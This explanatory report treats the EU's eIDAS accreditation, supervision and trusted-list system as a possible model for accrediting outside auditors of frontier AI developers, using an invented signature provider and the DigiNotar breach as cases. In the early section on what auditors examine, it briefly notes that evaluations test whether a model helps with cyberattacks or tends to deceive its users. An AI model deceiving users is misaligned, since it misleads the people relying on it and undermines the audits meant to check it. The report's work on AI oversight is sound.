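# The EU's Trusted List and Accreditation of Trust-Service Providers as a Model for Approving Auditors of Frontier AI

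## What does it mean to accredit an auditor, and why look at EU signature law?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety claims, for instance that a new model gives no serious help with building a weapon, or that thieves could not easily copy it from the company's servers. Customers, insurers, investors and governments act on those claims but mostly cannot check them. An AI auditor is an outside organisation that checks the claims on their behalf. But a customer who cannot inspect the model usually cannot inspect the auditor's work either, and so needs some reason to trust the auditor.

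The European Union faced a similar problem in its law on electronic signatures. The law sets out who may audit the companies that vouch for signatures, who checks those auditors, and how anyone's software can look up the outcome on a signed public list, called the trusted list. This law is therefore a possible model for approving the auditors of frontier AI.

### What AI auditors examine

Auditors would still be needed if developers were more open. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason (a full account of a model's safeguards would help people trying to break them) and that the rest takes expertise to interpret. They found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. The few with more access worked under private contracts, and the developer had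 a large say in the timing, scope and publication of their work. Readers of the resulting reports have little way of telling whether the evaluators were careful or were accommodating the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation.

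The word "audit" covers several kinds of work here. Some auditors test a model's capabilities and behaviour, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. These tests are usually called evaluations. Other audits cover the developer's safeguards and security, including how hard it would be to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. An auditor can also check whether the developer complies with the law or with its own safety framework, its published rules for identifying severe risks and deciding what safeguards they require.

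According to Brundage and colleagues, practice at the end of 2025 consisted mainly of testing models' capabilities and, increasingly, their behaviour. Assessments of safeguards and of companies' internal risk management were comparatively rare. The skills do not automatically transfer, so a team that is good at detecting deception by a model may not be good at reviewing board minutes or examining a data centre.

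Audits also differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe this, though they consider the top two not yet feasible. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

### Four terms and a baby's rattle

Discussions of how to approve auditors often run four things together.

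Accreditation is a formal attestation that an assessor is competent to carry out specified assessments.

Certification is an assessor's attestation that a product, service or organisation meets specified requirements.

Registration is the entry of an auditor in an official register, which need not involve any test of competence.

Supervision is the continuing watch that an authority keeps over those it has admitted, with the power to restrict, suspend or remove them.

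In the United States, nearly every children's product, such as a baby's rattle, must be tested by an outside laboratory that the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), has accepted. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, there are more than 600 such laboratories worldwide. To be accepted, a laboratory first needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the accreditor confirms that the laboratory is technically competent in certain test methods and has safeguards against commercial pressure on its staff and managers. The accreditor assesses the laboratory, not the rattle.

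Accreditation is also narrow. CPSC's public list of accepted laboratories gives each laboratory's scope rule by rule, with separate entries for rattles, pacifiers, magnets and the elastic tethers of yo-yo toys. A laboratory whose scope covers only the flammability of children's sleepwear cannot supply the test results for a rattle.

Certification applies to the rattle itself. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. American practice differs slightly, in that the laboratory reports its results and the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate based on them. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) on toy safety, which applies from August 2030, keeps a form of independent certification. For some toys, a "notified body", meaning an assessor designated by a member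 state, must examine the design and issue a certificate. An AI auditor can likewise either report its findings and leave the developer to declare the model safe, or certify that conclusion itself.

Registration was a separate step in the American system. In 2012 CPSC asked laboratories to submit their accreditation certificates and documents showing their scope, and it had to accept the accreditation before a laboratory counted as registered. That register therefore relied on a test of competence that someone else had carried out. A government could instead keep a register that any laboratory joins by filling in a form and paying a fee, but a parent who found a laboratory there would learn little more than that it exists.

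Supervision covers what happens afterwards. A laboratory can lose its best chemist, or start passing toys that should fail in order to keep a client. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) established procedures for suspending or withdrawing the Commission's acceptance of a laboratory, and laboratories that have faced such action now appear as inactive on its public list. The rattle must also be retested after any material change, and at intervals while production continues.

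The toy rules also cover in-house testing, which is relevant here because AI developers do much of their testing themselves. A manufacturer may use its own laboratory if the Commission finds that this would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The Commission calls such laboratories "firewalled". They must meet the ordinary accreditation requirements and have procedures for telling the Commission at once if the owner tries to influence a result.

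Each of the four answers can be good while another is bad. For example, an accredited laboratory may correctly report that a rattle is a choking hazard, and a safe rattle may carry a worthless certificate. Proposals for AI combine the four in different ways. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, describes calls for audits of particular uses of AI, a market of outside assessors who certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders working inside the companies. It warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

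### Who checks the accreditor?

If an auditor needs someone to vouch for it, then whoever vouches for it presumably needs the same. EU law ends this regress with a body appointed by the state. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), the general law on accreditation, each member state appoints one national accreditation body. It decides whether a conformity assessment body, an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies against stated requirements, is competent "to carry out a specific conformity assessment activity". It must also monitor the conformity assessment bodies it has accredited, and restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation of any that is no longer competent.

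Most of the other rules are meant to keep the accreditor from having a stake in the outcome. It works on a not-for-profit basis and may not sell assessments or consultancy, or own shares in an assessor. It also may not compete with its counterparts in other countries, so an assessor ordinarily cannot go abroad to find a more lenient accreditor. Those counterparts evaluate it regularly, and the results are public. In return, national authorities across the EU must accept the certificates of any accreditor that has passed this evaluation.

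European co-operation for Accreditation's *Relations with European Commission* calls accreditation "the last level of control". The organisation, which runs the peer evaluations, counts 150 pieces of EU legislation that refer to accreditation, on subjects from organic food to carbon trading. One of them is the EU's AI Act, which refers to accreditation for the notified bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

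### The stranger with a signed contract

Any of those 150 laws would illustrate accreditation, but signature law is a closer match for AI auditing than toy law is. To see why, one needs to know roughly how electronic signatures work.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), eIDAS for short, an electronic signature is any electronic data that a person attaches to other electronic data, or associates with it, in order to sign. A name typed at the foot of an email can be enough. Stronger signatures use cryptography. The signatory holds a secret key, which software applies to the document to produce the signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that this secret key made the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. A certificate is an electronic attestation that ties the public key to a particular person. A trust service is a service,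 such as issuing certificates or timestamping, on which strangers rely to check documents and identities. (A timestamp is evidence that a file existed at a given moment.)

Suppose a wholesaler in Finland receives a contract signed by the director of a Portuguese cannery, whom he has never met. The wholesaler's software can check that the signature matches the key, but not that the key belongs to the director. A fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a moment and put any name on them. Whoever issued the certificate was supposed to check the director's identity, but the wholesaler did not see this done. In legal terms, the wholesaler is a relying party, someone who acts on a signature without having checked the facts behind it.

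The EU addresses this problem by giving some companies that issue certificates a special legal status. An accredited conformity assessment body audits the company, and a public authority, the supervisory body, decides whether to make it a qualified trust-service provider. Its qualified services then have special legal effect. The wholesaler only needs to check whether the issuer holds this status and does not have to judge the issuer's procedures.

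A hospital that buys an AI system on the strength of an audit report is in a similar position. It may be sure that the report is genuine without knowing whether the audit was any good. AI auditing resembles assessment under eIDAS more closely than it resembles toy testing. A toy laboratory tests an object, whereas eIDAS assessors must be competent to assess a provider as well as its services. Brundage and colleagues likewise want AI auditors to examine the whole company, since risks can arise from its security or decision-making even when a model never reaches the public. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. A trusted list at least addresses that kind of problem by showing present and past status.

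A signature certificate certifies only that a certain key belongs to a certain person, whereas an auditor of frontier AI must judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Competent people may disagree about that even when they have all the evidence.

The EU first legislated on electronic signatures in 1999 with Directive 1999/93/EC, which each member state had to implement through its own law. On 23 July 2014 the European Parliament and the Council replaced it with eIDAS, which, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state. eIDAS also covered seals (the equivalent of a signature for an organisation), timestamps, registered electronic delivery, certificates that authenticate websites, and the recognition of national electronic identities across borders. An amendment of 11 April 2024 added the European Digital Identity Wallet, which lets people store and present proof of who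 they are. It also added new trust services, including electronic archiving and the attestation of attributes such as a person's qualifications.

### Why the question matters now

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The pledges, made under a September 2026 accord, are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

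Which parts of the EU's model would carry over to approving AI auditors? Even the auditor's role in that model is debatable. An AI auditor would audit a company, as a conformity assessment body does, but it would also issue statements that strangers rely on, as a trust-service provider does.

The lack of settled standards for AI safety assessment is a problem for the accreditation model, but may not rule it out. Accreditation attests competence in a specified assessment, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. EU toy law suggests that accreditation may still be possible without such a standard. Under the new EU regulation, a manufacturer that has followed published standards covering every relevant safety requirement assesses its own toy. If such standards do not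 exist, it must go to an accredited outside assessor. But that assessor can still work from the safety requirements in the regulation itself, and it is much less clear what would take their place for a frontier model.

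## How does a company become a qualified trust-service provider?

A company can sell certificates for electronic signatures in the EU without being a qualified trust-service provider. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the supervisory body takes action against such a company only after hearing of an alleged breach. Companies apply for qualified status so that their customers can make qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones and which every member state must recognise. Applicants must accept checks that begin before they issue their first qualified certificate and continue for as long as they keep the status.

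A national accreditation body first accredits a conformity assessment body (the assessor). The assessor audits the company under a conformity assessment scheme and, if it finds nothing wrong, certifies that the company meets the requirements. The supervisory body, a public authority, then does its own checks and decides whether to grant qualified status. The company may start offering qualified services only once the trusted list shows its qualified status.

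Farol, an invented company in Porto, wants to issue qualified certificates like the one the cannery director needs to sign contracts.

### Accrediting the assessor

For years, eIDAS mandated no scheme for these audits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2162* (2025), in force since 17 November 2025, now sets out what an assessor must be able to do and how it must work. An assessor needs accreditation to EN ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, together with ETSI EN 319 403-1. That standard, from the European standards organisation ETSI, adds requirements for assessing trust-service providers. ETSI's *General Policy Requirements for Trust Service Providers* covers the providers themselves and refers readers to EN 319 403-1 for the rules on their assessors. The accreditor must follow EN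 ISO/IEC 17011.

An assessor's accreditation certificate must show which of fourteen kinds of qualified service it may assess, from issuing signature certificates to recording data in electronic ledgers, and under which scheme. An assessor accredited only for timestamps cannot audit Farol. The accreditor must disclose an assessor's present and past scope, with dates, free of charge to anyone who asks.

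Each scheme needs an owner to maintain it, which may be a government body, a trade association or the assessor itself. An assessor that owns its scheme has limited room to make it lenient, because the accreditor evaluates the scheme and the European Commission's regulation fixes much of its content. For certificates like Farol's, the scheme must include seven ETSI standards, on matters such as how to establish an applicant's identity and what data a certificate contains, plus an eighth on trusted lists.

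The scheme must also require evidence that the assessor knows these standards, can provide a team of at least two qualified people, and has experience of at least three assessments. These may be assessments of trust-service providers or of information security management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to protect its data. The second option allows newcomers to qualify without having already audited trust-service providers.

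When a standard or scheme is revised, its owner must tell the accreditor, which ordinarily decides whether the change affects the assessors' ability to do the work. If an assessor cannot or will not adapt within the time allowed, the accreditor must suspend or withdraw its accreditation immediately. Some accreditors grant a "flexible scope", which lets an assessor add certain activities without a fresh evaluation. Assessors that already held accreditation under the older ETSI standard when the new regulation took effect may keep using it until 17 May 2027. Farol's assessor, accredited in 2022, is one of them.

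### The audit

Farol hires the assessor and pays for the audit. The assessor must determine whether Farol meets the requirements of eIDAS and the rules on managing security risks in Article 21 of the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. Many of the eIDAS requirements concern routine work. Farol must check the identity of everyone it issues a certificate to. It can do so in person, through a highly secure electronic identity, through an existing qualified signature, or by another method that an assessor has confirmed is reliable enough. Farol also needs competent staff and systems that resist tampering. If a customer loses a signing key and asks Farol to revoke the certificate, Farol must publish the revocation within 24 hours.

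On 2 February 2026, two auditors arrive in Porto. They read the company's procedures, watch clerks compare applicants with their identity cards, and test a sample of certificates. The only fault they find is that the pass of an employee who left in December still opens the room where Farol keeps its own signing keys.

Farol cancels the pass the same afternoon, but the auditors also want to see a procedure for cancelling the passes of people who leave. Under the European Commission's regulation, a scheme may not allow a certificate of conformity while any non-conformity remains, however small. The assessor could write a report listing the fault and an agreed timetable for correcting it, but that report would not help Farol, because new applicants must submit one confirming that they meet the requirements. The assessor does not issue the certificate and the required report until 27 March.

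The supervisory body can use the report to judge the audit as well as the company. The report must name the auditors, explain how they chose their samples, and give the number of person-days they spent on each stage. It also lists Farol's subcontractors and their sites, and states how far the auditors examined them. With these details, the supervisory body can question, for example, a two-day visit to a company with six sites. Someone at the assessor must sign the report. An electronic report needs a qualified signature, so assessors are customers of the industry they audit. Assessors must publish the certificates they issue, but the regulation doesn't require them to publish the reports.

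### The authority decides

Farol now holds a certificate of conformity but has no qualified status. As the European Commission explains in the preamble to its regulation, only the supervisory body grants or withdraws that status. It has to verify the company's compliance as well as analyse the assessor's report, so a good report does not oblige it to grant the status. This is an important safeguard against an assessor that is lenient with a paying client. A system for AI auditors that copied accreditation and certification without this step would leave the final decision to a firm that the developer pays.

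On 7 April 2026 Farol notifies the supervisory body that it intends to start. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1572* (2025) governs this stage. Farol must send the audit report, its planned start date and its termination plan, which covers what would happen to its services and records if it closed. The supervisory body examines them using the methodology it is required to have for such cases.

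The supervisory body has three months to decide, until 7 July in Farol's case. Within that time it must ask the authorities responsible for NIS 2 to look into Farol's cybersecurity, and they have two months to answer. Either authority can take longer if it gives its reasons and says when it will finish. The applicant must keep waiting in the meantime, because silence does not count as approval.

On 29 June the supervisory body grants Farol qualified status, but the European Union lets a provider start issuing qualified certificates only after the trusted list shows that status. The entry appears on 1 July, and Farol issues its first qualified certificate that afternoon. Because listing comes first, a relying party's software should be able to find the issuer of any new qualified certificate on the list. Farol may also now display the EU trust mark, a logo for qualified services, if its website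 links to the list.

### Staying on the list

The European Commission's regulation requires the assessor to return at least once a year for a surveillance assessment of each service. The provider must also undergo a full audit at least every 24 months, again at its own expense. It must tell the supervisory body about a planned audit at least a month ahead and let the body's officials observe if they ask to. It must also send the supervisory body the audit report, even if the findings are unfavourable, within three working days of receiving it.

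Under the European Union's rules, the supervisory body can audit a provider at any time or ask an assessor to do so, and the provider pays in either case. The rules do not require it to choose the assessor that the provider normally hires, so it can use these audits to check that assessor's earlier work if it has the staff and suspects a problem.

A provider must also give the supervisory body a month's notice of any change to a qualified service, and three months' notice if it intends to stop. The supervisory body may request more information or a new assessment, and may attach conditions before allowing the change. Farol's surveillance assessment in March 2027 goes well, and on 5 April it gives notice that a contractor will soon check applicants by video call, so that they no longer have to visit an office. The assessor watches the contractor's staff at work and confirms that the method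 identifies people with a high level of confidence. The video checks begin on 7 June.

Qualified providers must notify the supervisory body and the people affected of any security breach or disruption that has a significant impact. eIDAS gives them 24 hours from the incident itself, whereas non-qualified providers have 24 hours from when they become aware of it. The deadline for qualified providers is oddly strict, since months may pass before anyone discovers an incident.

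These notices are the only part of the process described here that the EU is currently revising. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would send breach notices through a single EU portal. It would leave the rules on audits, qualified status, liability and fines unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's copy of eIDAS with the proposed changes marked. The member states agreed in October 2026 to replace the single portal with an entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A June compromise text by the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, also changes nothing in eIDAS except where these notices go.

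None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would probably settle its position in February 2027. The part of the Omnibus already in force, since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the AI Act. The EU published a corrigendum to the 2024 amendment of eIDAS in April 2025, but the EU's consolidated text shows no resulting change in the relevant articles.

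### Losing the status

On 10 January 2028 Farol tells the supervisory body that its next full audit will begin on 14 February. An official comes to observe. The auditors play back a sample of video calls and find that the contractor, which Farol pays per application, has often passed people without asking them to show an identity card. One person it passed this way, in November 2027, was a fraudster who obtained a certificate in the cannery director's name.

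Farol revokes that certificate at once and notifies the supervisory body and the real director. If the 24-hour rule is read literally, the deadline had passed three months before Farol knew of the fraud. The assessor delivers its report on Monday 13 March, and Farol has to pass it on by Thursday.

The assessor also suspends Farol's certificate of conformity. Under the European Commission's regulation, the scheme must require a provider to inform the supervisory body immediately of any change to its certificate, and to stop providing and advertising the service until the supervisory body reconfirms its status. The assessor can therefore halt Farol's sales while the supervisory body considers the case, although it cannot withdraw Farol's qualified status.

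The supervisory body gives Farol until 19 May to replace the contractor and recheck everyone who applied by video. eIDAS does not fix the length of the remedy period, so the body chooses the date. By 19 May Farol has a new contractor but has rechecked only 900 of 4,000 customers.

A provider that misses a deadline does not automatically lose its status. The European Union requires the supervisory body to withdraw the status where this is justified, in particular by the extent, duration and consequences of the failure. Here the faulty checks went on for eight months and affected thousands of people, at least one of whom was a criminal. On 5 June 2028 the supervisory body withdraws the qualified status of Farol's certificate service and informs the body that runs the trusted list, which updates the entry. If Farol had also offered qualified timestamps, the supervisory body could have let that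 service keep its qualified status.

The assessor must refuse a certificate over a single former employee's pass, whereas the authority may weigh how serious a failure is before it withdraws a provider's qualified status. This division leaves most of the judgement about consequences to a public body. It also means that a provider with known faults can stay on the list for some time while it corrects them.

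The supervisory body must also withdraw a provider's qualified status if the authorities responsible for NIS 2 or data protection inform it that the provider has broken the rules they enforce, and the extent, duration and consequences of the breach justify withdrawal. The provisions for these cases do not mention a period in which the provider can remedy the breach.

Farol may also face a fine. Each member state must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €5 million or 1 per cent of the worldwide annual turnover of the undertaking to which the provider belongs, whichever is higher. The fine in a particular case may be smaller. In some countries the supervisory body starts the case and a court imposes the fine. The same rule applies to non-qualified providers, so a company cannot avoid fines by never applying for qualified status.

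### Damages, insurance and closing down

Before anyone noticed the fraud, the false director signed a contract with the Finnish wholesaler, who paid a deposit of €60,000 for sardines that never arrived. The wholesaler wants his money back from Farol.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a trust-service provider is liable for damage it causes, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. The wholesaler would have to prove intention or negligence if the provider were non-qualified. Because Farol is a qualified provider, the law presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. This rule makes sense because the wholesaler cannot know how Farol supervised its contractor, while Farol has the contracts and the recordings. The wholesaler must still show that he suffered a loss and that it resulted from a breach of Farol's obligations. National liability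 law governs the details.

Farol could have limited its liability by telling customers in advance that its certificates were for contracts of up to €20,000 and making that limit recognisable to third parties. It would then not have been liable for damage from using a certificate for a larger contract.

Article 13, which contains the presumption, covers only trust-service providers. The wholesaler would need another legal basis to sue the assessor that approved the video checks or the authority that granted Farol its status. The presumption would not apply to AI auditors if the law treated them as assessors, but if it treated them as trust-service providers, they would have to prove that they had taken care whenever a faulty audit caused damage.

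Qualified providers must have sufficient financial resources, appropriate liability insurance, or both, so that they can pay any damages they owe. eIDAS does not set an amount and leaves the details to national law. After an audit, the supervisory body can demand evidence of the resources or insurance, among other documents.

Farol closes in the autumn of 2028 because it has lost its main product. Under its termination plan, a provider in Lisbon takes over Farol's records and certificate database. Every qualified provider needs such a plan from the start, and the supervisory body must verify that the plan exists and that the provider applies it correctly. The European Commission adds in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2530 that providers should keep the plan up to date and work out in advance how events such as a merger would affect it.

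The records matter because a signature may need to be checked after the company that issued the certificate has closed. Some of Farol's honest customers used their certificates to sign fifteen-year leases. Their signatures can still count as qualified after Farol closes, if the certificate was qualified and valid when the customer signed. In a dispute in 2040, a court may need to know what status Farol had on a particular day in 2027.

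## What is the EU Trusted List, and who relies on it?

The court in 2040 could look up Farol's status in Portugal's trusted list, which keeps old entries permanently. Every member state publishes such a list. "EU Trusted List" is a loose name for all the national lists together with the List of Trusted Lists, a central file from the European Commission. For each country, the central file gives the web address of the national list and the public keys for checking its signature, but it does not name providers.

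*Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, the status page of the Portuguese government's signature-checking service, showed 30 working national lists on 21 September 2026, those of the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It also showed one closed list, presumably the United Kingdom's, since its date was the day the UK left the single market. Different kinds of authority run the lists. For example, Poland's central bank signs the Polish list, and Portugal's National Security Office signs the Portuguese one.

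### What an entry contains

All the lists follow a technical specification called TS 119 612. ETSI (2015) published the version that applied until April 2026, and the main fields are still in use. Farol's entry would look like this on its first day on the list and on the day it loses its status:

| Field | 1 July 2026 | 5 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Farol's registered name, tax number and address | Same |
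| Type of service | Issuing qualified certificates for electronic signatures | Same |
| Digital identity | The public key for checking certificates from Farol | Same |
| Current status | Granted | Withdrawn |
| Status since | 1 July 2026, 09:00:00 UTC | 5 June 2028, 14:00:00 UTC |
| Status history | None | Granted from 1 July 2026 |

Software relies mainly on the digital identity. A fraudster can call his company Farol, but without Farol's secret key he cannot produce certificates that match the public key on the list. If Farol changes its key, the service gets a new entry.

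A large provider may use dozens of keys, all certified by one master key, and the authority may list only the master key. That keeps the list short, but ETSI points out that if one service under the master key loses its status, all the others under that key lose theirs too.

Each list must contain a field with the value 65535, which means that the operator will never remove past information. A provider therefore stays on the list even if its only service has lost its status. When Farol closes, the list's operator replaces Farol's address with the operator's own contact details for enquiries.

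A company's presence on the list does not prove that it is qualified. Member states may also list non-qualified services if they label them clearly, so a relying party has to check the type of service, its status and the dates.

### Why the lists carry signatures and expiry dates

The Finnish wholesaler's software downloads the Portuguese list over the internet, where someone could tamper with it. The Portuguese authority therefore signs the list, and the software checks the signature with a key from the central file. The Commission seals the central file.

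The certificate for the Commission's seal on the central file comes from DigitalSign, a Portuguese provider. Checking whether DigitalSign is qualified requires the Portuguese list, and checking that list requires the central file. The Commission avoids this circle by publishing digests of its certificates (short codes computed from them) in the EU's Official Journal. Software can compare the certificate on the central file with these digests and, if it matches one, trust it without consulting the Portuguese list.

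An old list still has a genuine signature, so in July 2028 an attacker could send the wholesaler the Portuguese list from May, which shows Farol's status as granted. To prevent this, every list states when its next update is due, at most six months after its date of issue. Software must discard the list once the due date has passed, and the authority has to issue a new one by then even if nothing has changed. Portugal issued its 120th list on 7 September 2026, with the next due by 7 March 2027. Poland set its next update only three months after issue.

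Six months is still a long time to rely on a provider that has lost its status. The authority must publish a new list sooner if a status changes, but a program that keeps its copy until the expiry date will miss the change. Such a program could use a list from late May 2028 to treat Farol as qualified until late November. ETSI tells developers to allow for earlier updates, so how quickly a withdrawal takes effect in practice depends partly on how often their programs check for a new list.

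### Checking a lease

On 6 March 2028 a baker in Porto signs a fifteen-year lease using a certificate that Farol issued to her in September 2026, after a clerk checked her against her identity card. Farol loses its status on 5 June 2028. The baker applies for a loan that September, and the bank wants to know whether her signature on the lease is valid.

The bank's software goes through these steps:

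1. It checks the signature against the lease and the public key in the baker's certificate. They match, so nobody has altered the lease since she signed it.
2. It reads the certificate, which names Farol as the issuer and contains a standard statement that it is a qualified certificate for signatures. The certificate also shows that the baker's secret key is in a qualified signature creation device, which a qualified signature requires.
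3. It downloads the central file, checks the Commission's seal, and uses the file to find and check the Portuguese list.
4. It searches that list for the name and key that issued the baker's certificate. It finds Farol's service, with the status "withdrawn" since 5 June 2028.
5. It looks in the history for the status on 6 March 2028 and finds "granted".
6. It checks that the certificate had not expired by 6 March and that Farol had not revoked it. The European Union requires qualified providers to supply this information free of charge, even after a certificate has expired.

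The lease passes. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) sets out how to read the lists, and its rule is that a certificate "is or was" qualified at a particular date and time. A program that checked only Farol's current status would wrongly reject the lease, though it would have been right to reject it if the baker had signed on 10 June.

The bank also needs evidence that the baker signed in March. The date in a signature may come from the signatory's own computer, whose clock anyone can set back. A qualified timestamp from another provider would show that the signed lease existed on 6 March. Without a timestamp or similar evidence, the bank knows only that the signature existed in September, when Farol was no longer qualified. The status history is therefore of limited use unless people can prove when they signed.

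The fraudster who posed as the cannery director would have passed the same checks. His certificate came from a service with granted status, and Farol did not revoke it until February 2028. Revocation takes effect only when the provider publishes it, so his contract with the wholesaler would still pass in September. The list shows that an authority had approved the issuer, but that does not guarantee that the issuer identified this customer properly.

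The list also doesn't show problems with a provider before its status changes. Anyone who looked up Farol in the twelve weeks between the assessor's report and the withdrawal would still have seen the word "granted".

### What listing changes in law

According to the European Commission's *EU Trusted Lists*, the national lists have a "constitutive effect", meaning that a provider and its services are qualified only if they appear there as qualified. Farol therefore had to wait for its entry before it could begin the service or use the EU trust mark.

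Listing in Portugal is also enough for the other member states. The European Union requires each of them to recognise qualified signatures, seals and timestamps from the others, along with newer services such as electronic archiving. A Finnish authority cannot require Farol to pass a Finnish audit first. A public body that offers an online service cannot ask users from other member states for a signature with a higher security level than a qualified one.

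A signature from an unlisted company may still be valid, and courts cannot reject it as evidence solely because it is not qualified. But it does not automatically have the effect of a handwritten signature, so the wholesaler might have to persuade a court that it is reliable.

The lists were first intended for public authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 October 2009* (2009) required member states to publish them from 28 December 2009. The EU was then setting up government portals where businesses could complete formalities in other countries, and officials needed a way to check foreign signatures.

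Anyone can now use the lists. In 2017 the European Commission launched a website for browsing them. The Commission also maintains a free software library for checking signatures, as Biometric Update's *eIDAS Dashboard evolving to meet Europe’s broad digital ID ambitions* reported in July 2026. Web browser makers, however, keep their own lists of companies that may issue website certificates.

Some non-EU countries publish lists in the same format. The Commission has a separate central file for them, starting with Moldova and Ukraine. According to slides by Apladas (2022), the Commission aimed to recognise these countries' signatures as "advanced", one level below "qualified". A place on the Ukrainian list therefore gives a provider less recognition in the EU than a place on the Portuguese one.

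### How many providers, and what changed in 2026

The 27 member states had 266 qualified providers and 2,391 qualified services on 1 May 2026, according to Certyneo's *eIDAS adoption across the 27 European Union member states* (2026), a vendor's tally of the lists behind the Commission's central file. The number of providers is more meaningful, because a service gets another entry when it changes its key, and dozens of services may share one entry if they use the same master key. A country with many entries therefore does not necessarily have a large market.

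The format of the lists changed on 29 April 2026. The old format had no codes for the kinds of qualified service that the 2024 amendment of eIDAS added. The European Commission also changed the rules for signing the lists, to prevent "certain known and reported vulnerabilities". The annex to its decision, which iGrant.io reproduces in its *eIDAS* documentation, requires each signature to refer to the entire file. If a signature covered only part of a list, an attacker might be able to add a false entry to the rest without invalidating the signature.

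The Commission adopted the decision six months before it applied, to give relying parties time to adapt their software. The central file was still in version 5 of the format in mid-April 2026, according to an earlier copy of the Portuguese *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)* page. By 21 September that file and all the national lists were in version 6.

One of the new services is remote signing, in which a provider keeps customers' signing keys on its own secure equipment and signs with them when customers tell it to. Under the old format, lists could show this only as a detail of a certificate service. The Tyche Institute's *Where eIDAS 2.0 puts remote signing on the map* (2026) found 114 entries for remote signing on 15 June, from 35 providers in ten countries. National authorities had granted all of them between 18 May and 3 June. Italy had 78 entries, while Germany, France and Spain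 had none.

The Tyche Institute attributes this burst to the change in the rules rather than to market growth. The lists are public and machine-readable, so the institute could count the entries without asking any authority for data, and other outsiders can monitor whom each country approves and when.

### Where to look up the assessors

Farol's entry has no field for the assessor that audited it, and the trusted lists do not cover assessors. The European Union requires member states to notify the Commission of their assessors' names, addresses and accreditation details, which the Commission passes on to all member states. The law does not require a signed, machine-readable public list of assessors.

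A member of the public can instead ask the national accreditation body, which must keep details of an assessor's past scope for at least six years under the Commission's 2025 regulation on assessors. Farol's own history stays on the trusted list permanently. In 2040, a court could still look up Farol's status in 2028, but it might no longer be able to find out whether the assessor's accreditation covered signature certificates at the time.

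Assessors also publish their own lists, which can be incomplete. *Customer list trust service providers according to eIDAS*, published by the German assessor TÜV NORD, includes only certificates that the customer has approved for publication. If a provider is missing, a reader cannot tell whether it failed its audit, never had one, or preferred not to appear.

The wholesaler rarely needs any of this, because the supervisory body has already reviewed the assessor's report and the list shows its decision. A hospital that relies directly on an AI auditor's report would have no such decision to look up. It would need to know whether the auditor was accredited for that kind of assessment on the date of the report, but the EU's trusted lists do not show this for any assessor.

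## How well has the eIDAS system caught bad providers?

In the best-known failures of European certificate issuers, the first public warning came from someone other than the auditor or the supervisory body. But these cases are a skewed sample, because assessors do not have to publish their reports and the public rarely hears when one makes a company correct its procedures. The cases show how an audited company can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how many failures the audits prevented.

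### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates for websites as well as qualified certificates for signatures. It failed in 2011, when the 1999 directive was still in force, but the Dutch system already had the main parts of today's eIDAS system. An accredited auditor examined the company, and the telecoms regulator, OPTA, kept a register of qualified providers and could remove companies from it. DigiNotar had been on the register since 2003.

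DigiNotar's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), reported few problems. For De Bruijn's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), PwC tested a selection of transactions and the controls on one kind of website certificate. The only exception it noted was a field missing from the certificates. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met ETSI's standards for qualified certificates and some website certificates.

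Less than eight months later, on 17 June 2011, an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach, found that on 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete.

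One of these certificates was for Google's websites. In August attackers used it to pose as Google to about 300,000 internet users, almost all of them in Iran, and could probably read what those people sent and collect their passwords. (The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of people.)

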